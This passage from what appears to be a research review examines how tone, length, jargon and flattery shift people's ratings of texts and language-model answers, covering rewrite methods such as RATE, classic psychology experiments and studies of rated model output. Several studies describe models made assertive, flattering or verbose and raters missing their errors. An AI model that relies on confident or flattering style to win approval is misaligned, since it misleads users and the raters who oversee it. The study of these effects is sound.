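Here r is everything in the text apart from the feature, and Y(1, r) and Y(0, r) are a reader's responses with and without the feature. E is an average over readers and r, with the same distribution of r for both terms. In the natural effect, r can differ between texts with and without the feature.

In practice a researcher has to summarize r in a limited set of numbers, and whatever the summary leaves out can bias the estimate. Lin and colleagues give a limit for this bias:

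> (bias)² ≤ σ² · ν² · C_Y² · C_D²

The first term, σ², is the average squared error in predicting responses from the feature and the summary. The method weights the texts to make those with and without the feature comparable, and ν² is the average squared weight. C_Y and C_D are the researcher's assumptions about how much the missing information would improve the predictions and the weights.

A more detailed summary usually lowers σ² but can raise ν². With enough detail, one can almost tell from the rest of the text whether the feature is present, so there are few comparable texts without it. Lin and colleagues tried the method on Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, where a clinical trial provided the true effect. Every 95% confidence interval contained the true effect, but every one also contained zero, so the estimates were too imprecise to show that there was an effect.

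Another approach is to split a text's numerical representation into a content part and a style part, then change only the style part. In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, Wibisono and Wang (2026) let the researcher decide what must stay the same in each application and treat the rest as style. Whether a review is positive or negative can then be content in one study and style in another. They first tested two existing style representations on invented reviews of food and drink. A style representation should not reveal what a review is about, but a classifier could tell food from drink using either one, with accuracies of 0.97 and 0.96, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

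Their own method reduced this to 0.52 on the invented reviews but did worse on more varied text. With 20,000 news headlines, the "style" part mostly captured grammatical structure. With restaurant reviews, the rewrites kept the restaurant, dish, taste and sentiment fairly well on average, but some had errors in grammar or meaning. A good average is only partly reassuring in a rating study, because each rater judges particular texts and the errors may be more common in some styles than in others.

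### Ways to control a rewrite

In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared the smallest possible edit, adding or replacing a single word, with full rewrites of claims from scientific papers. Four researchers checked 282 of the altered claims and judged 81.8% to be consistent with the originals. The share was 90.0% when a model had inserted one decorative word, such as "noteworthy", and 74.5% when it had rewritten the claim to impress reviewers.

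Adding a cautious word is more likely to change an answer's content than adding a decorative one. Wu and colleagues added "approximately" to "46.6% of participants", for example, which made the claim less precise. They also asked 11 AI models whether a table or figure supported each claim. On average, adding a cautious word made every model more likely to answer yes, whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim. A careful checker would also accept a weaker claim more readily, so the models may have treated the hedges as content. Single-word edits are also limited because one word rarely makes an answer warm or funny.

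Larger changes of tone usually need a rewrite. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a common design in which a model rewrites a base answer to exaggerate one feature, such as jargon, while keeping roughly the same length. People then choose between the base answer and the rewrite. Some experiments with warm and neutral answers also start from one base answer. This removes the large differences between independently written answers, but the rewriting model's own habits still affect only one side of the comparison.

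Those habits can change the meaning even when the task is a light edit. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), a student wrote that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, so "perhaps America is not ready". A model told to correct the grammar dropped the "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The model was also given an expert's comments on the essay, which may have led it to change more than the grammar.

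Experimenters can match the versions for length, which removes one important difference in style. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) does this for 1,800 pairs of creative texts, all grammatical and factually accurate. Two accurate texts of equal length can still differ in content, as the neutral and confident peppermint answers do. A strict word limit can also change the content. If the warm answer must fit into 38 words, its seven extra words have to replace some of the advice. Padding the neutral answer avoids that but makes it wordier, which readers may dislike.

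The most direct check is to compare the versions claim by claim. The comparison has to go both ways, because looking only for the original's claims in the rewrite will find losses but miss additions. Even then, two texts with the same claims can differ in emphasis or implication, and people disagree about when a change in wording changes the meaning. The four researchers in the study by Wu and colleagues agreed that most rewrites were faithful, but often disagreed about which ones weren't. Their agreement measured by kappa was 0.25, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa is lowered by the rarity of unfaithful rewrites, and a measure less sensitive to that rarity gave 0.71.

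Automatic similarity scores are a poor substitute for checking directly whether content has changed. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues made papers sound less confident, hedges rose from 1.5 to 13.6 per 1,000 words, but a standard similarity score stayed at 0.998 out of 1.

An expert can notice that a rewrite now claims more than the evidence supports, which a layperson could miss. Hosking and colleagues used expert error checks in their work on assertive answers. The expert should not know the hypothesis or which text is the original, but will still see each answer's tone and may be influenced by it. To avoid this, someone else can list each version's claims in plain wording, and the expert can compare only the lists. The person who makes the lists still sees the tone, so two people should do it independently.

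Some pairs should serve as a baseline, either identical texts or neutral rewrites of neutral answers. The hotel study had no identical pairs and only an imperfect version of the neutral rewrites. Neither baseline can detect content drift that occurs only when the model rewrites an answer in a particular tone.

### Rewriting twice

If a model always tidies the text it rewrites, a fair comparison needs both versions being compared to be tidied. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) do this in *RATE* by rewriting each answer twice. They developed the method for reward models, but in principle it works for any ratings, including those given by people.

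Let yᵢ be an existing answer to prompt xᵢ, and let R(xᵢ, yᵢ) now stand for its rating. Let wᵢ be 1 if the answer has the feature of interest, such as warmth, and 0 if it does not. Re(y, w) is a rewrite of y that sets the feature to w. The simple method compares each answer with its rewrite. RATE compares the rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite:

> If wᵢ = 1: δᵢ = R(xᵢ, Re(Re(yᵢ, 0), 1)) − R(xᵢ, Re(yᵢ, 0))
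>
> If wᵢ = 0: δᵢ = R(xᵢ, Re(yᵢ, 1)) − R(xᵢ, Re(Re(yᵢ, 1), 0))

The estimated effect of the feature is the average of δᵢ over all answers. For the neutral peppermint answer, a model would write a warm version and then rewrite that version to be neutral again. Readers would rate these two texts and never see the original.

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on a feature that should have no effect: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. GPT-4o, the rewriting model, corrected the typos without being asked. One review originally scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 after a rewrite that made it start with a consonant, and −5.6 again after a second rewrite that restored the vowel. For this review, the simple method gives an estimate that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points (−7.6 minus −5.6), while RATE gives the correct answer of zero (−5.6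 minus −5.6). Across the whole set, the simple estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the model's unwanted changes follow the same distribution in both directions, and that their effect on the rating simply adds to the effect of the feature. Corrected typos fit the first assumption well, but content drift often does not, because a model tends to add different things when it makes an answer warmer than when it makes it neutral.

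RATE therefore handles some kinds of drift better than others. If the first rewrite simplifies the peppermint answer and drops the figure of 12 weeks, the second can't restore it except by chance, so both texts lack it and the loss cancels out. An addition can survive as a difference between the texts. If a warm rewrite of the basil answer promises that the plant "will soon perk up", the rewrite back to neutral may well remove the promise, and readers then compare a text that has it with one that doesn't. Hedges can differ in the same way, because a model that removes "may" for a confident version will probably put it back for a cautious one. The final pair still needs a claim-by-claim comparison.

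## Psychology experiments on delivery and on comparison

A speaker can give the same talk in two different manners, so an experiment on lectures can avoid the changes in content that come with rewriting a text. The most famous study of a lecturer's manner did not compare two deliveries of the same talk.

### The Doctor Fox lecture

In 1973 Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly had an actor give a lecture as "Dr. Fox" on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about. According to Armstrong (1980), he looked distinguished, sounded authoritative and had an impressive invented biography. The talk, scheduled for an hour with half an hour of discussion, consisted of double talk, contradictions and irrelevant humour. Across three occasions, 55 people heard it, including psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers. In a questionnaire afterwards, they called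 the lecture clear and stimulating, and none had realized it was nonsense.

Knight, in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, gives the study's hypothesis that a sufficiently impressive lecture can leave experienced students satisfied that they have learned something, even if its content is meaningless. The study could not show that the actor's delivery was responsible, because it had no control group that heard the same nonsense from a dull speaker or a sound lecture from the same actor. The biography may have impressed the audience, or they may have been polite about an unfamiliar subject. People can also call a talk stimulating without believing they learned anything from it. Peer and Babad, in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, repeated the study with the original video and concluded that "educational seduction" was not the explanation.

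A later experiment did include comparison groups. According to its abstract, which Discover magazine reproduces, 207 students watched lectures that differed in how much content they covered and how "seductive" the delivery was, then rated the lecture and took a 26-question test. Students rated the seductive lectures higher but also scored better on the test after them, so the higher ratings were partly deserved. More content also raised test scores, but it raised ratings only when the delivery was unseductive. Students rated highly seductive lectures about the same however much they covered.

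That last result is more worrying for ratings of language models than a fixed bonus for charm would be. A fixed bonus would cancel out between two equally charming models, so the one with better content would still win. But if charm makes raters less sensitive to content, the better model loses some of its advantage even when both models are equally charming.

### One script, two deliveries

Carpenter, Wilford, Kornell and Mullaney (2013) kept the script the same and varied only the delivery. In one video the instructor stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke fluently without notes. In the other she slumped, looked away and read haltingly from notes. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember significantly more, but their actual recall was not significantly better. In a second experiment students received the script to study after the video, and the delivery made no significant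 difference to how long they studied. In both experiments, students rated the fluent instructor as better prepared and more effective.

These students seem to have mistaken smooth delivery for their own learning. This resembles a change in perceived content, but a student could also think that both videos contained the same information and that the fluent one was easier to remember. A non-significant difference in recall also does not prove that the students learned equally well.

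Later experiments only partly reproduced these results. Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors*, used a 22-minute lecture that the same instructor gave either confidently or hesitantly. Students again rated the fluent instructor higher, but they were not more confident overall that they had learned the material. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, found the original pattern. Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020), in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, concluded that fluency can also improve actual learning. The effect on ratings of the instructor is therefore better established than the illusion of having learned more.

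### When richer or longer wording lowers ratings

An enthusiastic tone can make a written text less convincing. In König and Jucks's *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information*, 270 German students each read one version of an answer from an invented health forum. The answer explained how a type of brain scan works and described a study that combined it with artificial intelligence. The enthusiastic version added remarks such as "I think the topic is fascinating!" to the full neutral text, and the researchers expected these remarks to make the answer more convincing.

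Instead, on scales from 1 to 7, the average credibility of the information fell from 5.11 to 4.48, and the author's perceived expertise fell from 5.44 to 4.90. Ratings of how manipulative the author seemed rose from 2.70 to 3.85. Credibility changed by a little over half a standard deviation and manipulativeness by almost one. Both changes were larger than the difference in perceived detail between the romantic and neutral hotel descriptions, which was 0.3 standard deviations.

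The effect of enthusiasm also depended on the author's employer. In half of the posts the author said he worked at a university, and in the other half for an industry association. Enthusiasm lowered ratings of the scientist's integrity from 4.79 to 4.28 but left the lobbyist's unchanged. König and Jucks suggest that people expect scientists to be dispassionate. They also note that the woman who asked the question had written neutrally, so readers may have expected a neutral reply. If that is right, the same warm answer could be rated higher after a chatty prompt than after a dry one.

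The extra remarks were not all pure tone, because calling a result "groundbreaking" makes a claim about its importance. This problem is greater in a second experiment, reported in *Effects of Positive Language and Profession on Trustworthiness and Credibility* (König and Jucks, 2020). In it, 242 students read a forum post that recommended a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder on the strength of a new study. The positive version called the study "magnificent" and its method "exemplary". The positive wording lowered credibility from 3.75 to 3.24, but agreement that the drug works hardly differed (3.80 for the neutral version and 3.95 for the positive one).

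Long words can do similar harm. In a survey of 110 Stanford students, 86% admitted to using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, tested whether this works. He took extracts from six graduate school application essays and made two new versions of each. In the most complex version, he replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in a thesaurus. In the moderately complex version, he replaced every third such word. Each of 71 students read one extract, decided whether to admit the applicant and said how confident they were. On the resulting scale from −7 to 7, the originals averaged 0.67, the moderately complex versions −0.17 and the most complex versions −2.1.

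Replacing words using a thesaurus can change a text's meaning, so the complex essays may just have been worse. To test this, Oppenheimer replaced the long words in a sociology abstract with short ones. If careless substitution had caused the low ratings, it should have lowered them here too, but readers rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 for the simplified abstract and 4.26 for the original. In another experiment, readers thought Descartes was more intelligent when they read the simpler of two published translations, whether or not they knew he was the author.

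These results are consistent in direction, but each is statistically weak. Oppenheimer reports the difference between the three kinds of essay as significant at the 5% level, but the F value he gives (2.46, with 2 and 70 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09. The correlation of −0.24 between complexity and rating just reaches the 5% level. The results for the abstract and the translations are also close to the threshold. All the readers were Stanford students, and Oppenheimer notes that experts might read jargon easily and distrust a text without it.

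Oppenheimer attributes the effect to *processing fluency*, or how easily people take in a text. A hard-to-read font also lowered ratings of an author's intelligence, from 4.50 to 4.04. But when the difficulty had an obvious cause, a printer low on toner, the ratings rose from 4.0 to 5.0. He thinks that readers tried to allow for the bad printing and overcorrected. With only 27 participants, this result is tentative, but it suggests that raters told to ignore style might start to penalize the more attractive answer.

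The experiment most like a vote on Arena tested the effect of length. Gligorić, Anderson and West (2019), in *Causal Effects of Brevity on Style and Success in Social Media*, took 60 Twitter posts of exactly 250 characters and paid people to shorten each one to eight different lengths without losing important information. A ninth version, one to five characters shorter than the original, served as a baseline for the effect of light editing. Other paid workers saw each version beside its original and chose the one they thought would get more retweets. Each pair received 50 votes, for a total of 27,000.

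Light editing alone helped, often because it corrected mistakes, and a majority preferred the lightly edited baseline version for 65% of the posts. Versions shortened by up to 30–40% did better still. Cuts of 10–20% did best, and heavy cuts did badly. In a pilot study, workers who chose the shorter post mentioned its concision, directness and clarity, while those who chose the original often said it was more informative or complete. Some readers evidently value the extra content, or apparent content, of a longer text, but the benefits of moderate cuts outweigh that loss.

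Gligorić and colleagues checked the content by asking someone three questions about each post after showing them only the shortened version. They kept a version only if all the answers were correct, except at the shortest length, where preserving the meaning was practically impossible. This check is better than asking readers whether two texts seem alike, but it misses small changes. One original post says of addiction that "it's not always easy", while the most successful version, which won 75% of the votes, says that it is "never easy". A reader of either text would answer that addiction is not easy, although the second makes a much stronger claim.

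These experiments on written text measured credibility, the author's perceived intelligence and likely retweets, but not perceived content. The enthusiastic forum post was less believable than the neutral one, but it may well have seemed more detailed, much as the humorous hotel descriptions seemed detailed but scored low on satisfaction.

### Two dictionaries

Most of these studies, apart from the brevity experiment, showed each person one version. People can judge the same qualities differently when they see two options side by side. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) demonstrated this by asking 116 students to imagine looking for a second-hand music dictionary with between $10 and $50 to spend. Some saw only one of the two dictionaries below, and others saw both. The website Read the Sequences gives the average prices they were willing to pay.

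| Dictionary | Price when seen alone | Price when seen together |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
| 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |

The preference reversed when students saw both dictionaries together. Hsee explains that most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect. Students who saw one dictionary therefore relied mainly on the cover. Those who saw both could tell that one had twice as many entries, and this affected the prices they gave. The price difference between the dictionaries seen alone was not significant (p=0.1), but the change between the two conditions was highly significant.

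The *evaluability hypothesis* generalizes this. When people compare options, a quality that is hard to judge alone gains weight relative to one that is easy to judge alone. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, stress that how hard a quality is to judge depends on what the person knows, and illustrate this with an experiment on CD players. One player had better sound, with 0.003% distortion instead of 0.01%, but held 5 discs instead of 20. Half of the 202 participants also learned that distortion usually ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%.

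| What participants knew and saw | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| No range given, one player | $212 | $256 |
| No range given, both players | $228 | $204 |
| Range given, one player | $222 | $177 |
| Range given, both players | $222 | $186 |

Without the range, people who each saw only one player paid more for the one with the larger capacity, while people who saw both paid more for the one with the better sound. This reversal disappeared when people were given the range, because they could then judge the sound of a single player.

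In a related experiment from Hsee (1998), people valued an overfilled cup with 7 ounces of ice cream more than an underfilled one with 8 ounces, unless they saw both. *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (2023) reports a mostly successful replication of three of Hsee's studies. According to SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), which describes a conference talk on the replication, people who saw one option at a time again preferred the smaller one in all three studies, with effects of 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations. Support was weaker for the finding that matters most for pairwise ratings, that people prefer the larger option when they see both.

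### What comparison should do to the pull of tone

Suppose that answer A contains more useful content than answer B by an amount Δc, and that B has the more attractive tone by an amount Δs. If readers see one answer each, the difference between the average ratings of A and B is

> a·Δc − b·Δs

where a and b are the weights that readers give to content and tone. In a pairwise rating the weights may change to a′ and b′. If content is hard to judge alone and tone is easy, the evaluability hypothesis predicts that a′/b′ is greater than a/b. Single-answer ratings then favour B and pairwise ratings favour A whenever

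> b′/a′ < Δc/Δs < b/a

For example, if answer A is one unit better in content and one unit worse in tone, invented weights of a = 0.2 for content and b = 0.5 for tone put A behind by 0.3. If comparison raises the content weight to 0.6 and the tone weight stays at 0.5, A leads by 0.1.

The peppermint answers show how this could happen. Suppose the neutral answer mentions heartburn and the warm one doesn't. Someone who sees only the warm answer has no particular reason to wonder about side effects, but someone who sees both can notice the omission and may decide that it matters more than the sympathy. In cases like this, tone should affect pairwise votes less than it affects scores for single answers.

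If two answers have the same content, Δc is zero and comparing them can't help. Comparison also helps little when readers can see a difference but can't evaluate it. If one answer recommends a 4-week course and the other a 12-week course, a layperson can see that they disagree, but not which is right. The reader may then trust whichever sounds more expert.

Comparison could even increase the effect of style, since some features of style are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 200 words is long for an answer about peppermint oil, but anyone can see which of two answers is longer. The number of headings or list items, like the number of entries in a dictionary, is also easy to compare side by side, and a reader may take the larger number as a sign of better content. The hypothesis therefore predicts that an obviously warm or humorous tone will have less influence when the answers visibly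 differ in substance, but that length may have more.

### From students to people who rate models

The lecture experiments are weaker evidence about model answers than the written ones, because text has no posture or eye contact and readers, unlike a lecture audience, can go back over it. An effect may even reverse between speech and text. König and Jucks cite a study in which an enthusiastic podcast seemed more interesting than a neutral version and its host more trustworthy. They found the opposite for enthusiastic posts.

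Readers in the experiments on forum posts were also judging a person who might have had something to gain. A chatbot has no visible employer, so its enthusiasm may seem less manipulative, or readers may suspect the company behind it instead. These experiments can't show which reaction is more likely.

Paid raters also differ from students in that they judge many texts, often quickly, and aren't tested afterwards. The workers in the brevity experiment earned 30 cents for five pairs and took a median of 20 seconds over each, which leaves little time to compare two long answers claim by claim. The workers were also predicting what other people would share, while a rater of model answers usually says which one is better. Workers who used social media every day favoured the short posts most, and those who read books every day favoured them least.

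Voters on Arena also differ in that they ask their own questions. König and Jucks point to a theory of persuasion in which people rely less on superficial cues when a topic matters to them personally. By that reasoning, tone should sway someone who wants to save a basil plant less easily than a student paid five euros to read about brain scans, or a rater working through other people's prompts.

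## Experiments in which people rated model answers

Several groups of researchers have tested how style affects people's ratings of text written by language models, often recruiting participants from websites that developers also use. The participants did the actual rating task rather than a similar one. Content is harder to control in these experiments than in a lecture with a fixed script, because a model usually wrote at least one of the versions and nobody compared them claim by claim.

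### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2023. They had five models write product descriptions, news summaries and answers to how-to questions. In some cases they also gave the model an instruction that raters never saw. They told it either to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic very well, or to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar. In other cases they asked for simple or complex language.

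Three separate groups made 7,200 annotations of 1,500 answers. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked which kinds of error each answer contained, and the third rated assertiveness and complexity. The researchers told people looking for factual errors to check claims in Wikipedia or Google. Because the hidden instructions might change how many mistakes the models made, the researchers also checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. This table shows how many answers contained a factual error according to the raters and the researchers, leaving out answers in which the model refused the task.

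| Hidden instruction | Raters | Researchers | Published difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 19.9 |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 14.3 |

Hosking and colleagues found half as many factual errors in cautious answers as in assertive ones, but raters marked errors about three times as often in the cautious answers. In the assertive answers, raters marked errors less than a tenth as often as the researchers did. The researchers conclude that people trust assertive answers more and are less likely to spot the errors in them.

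The percentages rest on few answers, apparently 14 of 57 for the assertive instruction, 6 of 48 for the cautious one and 12 of 59 for no instruction. By a rough calculation, the gap between assertive and cautious answers (22.3 points against 5.4) is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real. The gap between assertive answers and answers written without an instruction is less than one standard error. The effect may therefore come mostly from caution. Readers have good reason to look for mistakes in an answer that begins by admitting ignorance.

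The instructions substantially changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. When one model was asked how to make sloe gin, its ordinary answer was to put 500 grams of sloes in a jar with sugar and spices. Its assertive answer was to boil half a cup of sloes with sugar and water. Its cautious answer included a disclaimer that the model knew little about sloe gin and gave instructions for making regular gin instead.

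Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims, which left fewer chances for error. Refusals rose from 3.5% without an instruction to 24% with the cautious instruction. The comparison sensibly excluded refusals, but the remaining cautious answers may be to easier prompts.

The researchers' check partly addresses this problem by measuring whether the assertive answers actually contained more mistakes. It cannot show whether those mistakes were equally easy to find. For example, a wrong quantity in a recipe is harder to notice than advice about the wrong drink. The researchers, called "experts" in the paper, were its authors. They knew the hypothesis and could see each answer's tone, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

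Raters who miss a false claim are wrong about whether it is true, not about what the text contains. The ratings of repetition are closer to a measure of perceived content. Raters marked 1.2% of assertive answers as repetitive, while the researchers marked 10.5%. For answers generated without an instruction, the figures were 3.2% and 5.1%. Repetition is visible on the page, so this would be the strong version of the halo effect, but the researchers' 10.5% again represents only about six answers.

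An earlier experiment in the same paper gives clearer evidence of a halo effect. Raters sometimes saw an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Although they were told to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, they marked these answers as less accurate and more self-contradictory than answers shown with their own prompts.

### Assertiveness and quality scores

Across the answers in the experiment with hidden instructions, quality scores correlated at 0.68 with assertiveness ratings and at 0.53 with complexity ratings. Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction of causation is unclear, since people may find good answers more assertive.

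The correlation of 0.68 probably overstates the link between quality scores and a confident tone. Under the heading "Persuasiveness", raters had to say how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and a good answer is usually persuasive because it is good. The average quality scores for each instruction are better evidence. Assertive answers scored only slightly higher than answers written without an instruction, and cautious ones scored lowest.

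Hosking and colleagues also report early evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback may have raised Llama 2's assertiveness by more than its quality. At the same quality score, Llama 2 sounded more assertive than the other models, and Command 52B, a Cohere model that learned from human preference scores by a different method, sounded less assertive.

The paper calls this evidence preliminary, and it is weak because the two models came from different companies and differed in much besides training on human feedback. Llama 2 also changed its style more when told to, so it may have followed the hidden instructions more closely. A proper test would train copies of one model with and without human feedback and compare how assertive their answers sound.

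### Planted errors, short answers and bad grammar

In an experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues found that refusing a reasonable request lowered quality scores more than any other flaw, while factual errors lowered them much less. The models had made those errors themselves. For *Style Over Substance* (not the similarly named paper by Macharla Vasu and colleagues), Wu and Aji (2023) deliberately put errors in answers.

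The researchers had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways each. Some answers were correct, some contained minor or major factual errors, and some imitated an English learner who makes spelling or grammatical mistakes. Each kind had a version of about 100 words and another of about 50. The researchers read all the answers and edited those that did not fit the intended description. In one answer about stress, the major errors included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day and to practise "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

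On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 Americans compared the answers in pairs and could declare a tie. Together they compared every kind of answer with every other kind, in both orders, for each question, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. Another 20 people judged a sample of 200 of these comparisons. The paper calls them experts because each had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but they had no special knowledge of the topics.

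Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which every player starts with the same score, here 1,000. For two answers with ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

> E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a tie as a half. A lead of 100 points thus means an expected score of 0.64.

| Kind of answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
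| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| About 100 words, spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 |
| About 100 words, grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 |
| About 100 words, one minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| About 100 words, several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| About 100 words, several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |

When the crowd judged, several major factual errors lowered an answer's Elo rating by 66 points, bad grammar by 76 and halving the length by 121. When the experts judged, the major errors lowered it by 270 points, bad grammar by 54 and halving the length by 133. Under the Elo formula, a 100-word answer with major errors has an expected score of 0.58 against a correct 50-word answer with the crowd as judges and 0.31 with the experts.

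Careless voting could explain why the crowd's ratings are so close together, since random choices pull every rating towards 1,000. Agreement between the crowd and the experts was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.08. But random votes can't explain why the crowd penalised answers more for being short than for advising people to drink ten cups of coffee. The smaller differences in the experts' ratings deserve less weight, because some kinds of answer appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons.

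Raters may have been right to rate short answers lower, because a 50-word answer usually contains less advice than a 100-word one. The answers in good and bad English also differ in their advice, because GPT-4 wrote them separately. On stress, the answer in good English recommends sleep and meditation, while the misspelled one recommends deep breaths and a hobby.

Crowd raters were no better at detecting errors when Wu and Aji asked them to judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. Their accuracy rating was 963 for short correct answers and 955 for short answers with several major errors. In the abstract of the version published in 2025, Wu and Aji still report no significant improvement for crowd raters.

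This experiment helps explain how tone could affect ratings, although it did not vary tone. Raters who overlook absurd advice have to choose by something else, which here included length and could also include a confident or friendly tone.

### Flattery, jargon and extra words

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* describes an experiment that changed one feature of an answer at a time by rewriting answers twice. For each feature, GPT-4o produced 100 pairs, each containing one answer with more of the feature and one with less. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the result.

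Raters recruited through the website Prolific judged four features, including flattery, jargon and length. They had passed a test for rating AI output and had to justify every choice in writing, so they probably read more carefully than typical crowd workers. Excluding ties and split votes, they preferred the longer answer in 33.7% of pairs and the answer with more jargon in 20.9%. Each feature had about 90 pairs, so the margins of error are around ten percentage points, but both figures are clearly below half.

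These results contrast with the experiment by Wu and Aji, in which the crowd preferred longer answers. This is probably because the extra words in that experiment carried information, while the rewriting prompt here was to make an answer longer and change nothing else. That is hard to do, as the paper's example shows. The plain sentence is that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds a recommendation of at least 30 minutes a day and a mention of the hormone cortisol. It is also less certain, because it states only that people "may" experience the benefits.

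According to the paper, people chose the more structured answer as often as the reward models did, which is in roughly nine pairs in ten. It is unclear what these pairs compared, because the printed prompt for turning a structured answer back into a plain one is about removing agreeable language and does not mention structure. The prompt is identical to the one for removing flattery, so it is probably a misprint. If the researchers did use it, the pairs did not compare lists with plain prose.

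Flattery is the feature most like a change of tone. GPT-4o was instructed to make an answer more agreeable by validating the user's view and mirroring their language, without overdoing it. People chose the flattering version about half the time. Agreement among the three judges was 74.1%, close to the roughly 75% that random votes would give, so they did not consistently prefer the flattering version in some pairs and the other version in others. They may have been indifferent, or people who enjoy flattery may have offset those who dislike it.

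A result of 50% also does not show that a friendly tone has no effect. The prompts expressed opinions, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. An answer that validates this opinion may also make a different claim about art than one that doesn't. Some raters could have liked the friendliness but objected to the claim.

The fifth feature was vagueness, which meant touching on many aspects of a topic without explaining any of them. Making an answer vague changes its content, because general claims replace specific ones. The three authors judged the answers themselves, because the questions concerned research on language technology and needed specialist knowledge. In an example about research on clarification questions, they preferred the specific answer.

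Existing preference data also show little sign that raters reward a human-like tone. *HumT DumT* (2025) measured human-like tone in hundreds of thousands of texts from preference datasets. The preferred texts scored about 4% lower on average, but for greetings they scored 3% higher. The compared answers also differed in content, so the analysis cannot show that people disliked the tone itself.

### Words that human feedback promotes

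In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether raters prefer texts that contain words such as "nuanced" and "underscore", which language models use unusually often. Such word choices are harder to notice than flattery or extra length.

To find such words, Juzek and Ward had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts. Only one version had received further training, including on human preferences, and it used "nuanced" about 84 times as often as the other. They gave each word a score equal to the percentage increase in its use divided by 1,000, then added up the scores of all the words in a text.

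They then had the further-trained Llama write 500 abstracts of about 100 words from each of 50 lists of keywords. After discarding unsuitable ones, including any with notorious words such as "delve", they paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring abstracts from the same keywords. The experiment used the 30 pairs with the largest score differences. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 points and the low-scoring ones 1.7, but the two groups were almost equal in length.

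Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people on Prolific from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because companies often hire raters there. They excluded almost half for failing attention checks, answering too fast or completing too little. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, people chose the abstract with more of the promoted words over the other one 52.4% of the time.

The evidence for even this small preference is weaker than it looks. Juzek and Ward report a p-value below 0.01, but their test treats all the ratings as independent, although each participant supplied about 19 and each pair received about 135. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and pairs, which estimates the preference at 0.524 with a z-value of 33. That z-value compares the estimate with zero, but it should be compared with 0.5, which would mean no preference. The published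 figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 0.5 (p ≈ 0.13).

People chose the high-scoring abstract 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Readers may have come to recognise "nuanced" as a sign of machine writing, as has happened with "delve". Juzek and Ward noticed this pattern only after seeing the data and say it needs more evidence. Only about eight pairs contained the word, judging by the overall figures.

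The scoring method could also explain the result. A single "nuanced" adds 8.3 points, more than the high-scoring abstracts' average total of 7.2. An abstract could therefore enter the experiment because of that one word and contain few of the other promoted words. If readers like those other words, such an abstract would have little advantage.

### Why smaller changes have smaller effects

The abstracts in each pair shared a list of keywords, but Llama wrote them separately, so their claims could differ. Juzek and Ward looked through the pairs and saw no clear pattern of other differences in language, but they don't report comparing the claims.

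Changing only one or two words in an abstract would give tighter control. If one version says that the results "show" a need for more research and the other says that they "underscore" it, both describe the same study at the same length, and a checker has to examine only one word. But raters also have only that word to react to. Many will not notice the difference, and their choices will depend on chance or on which text came first.

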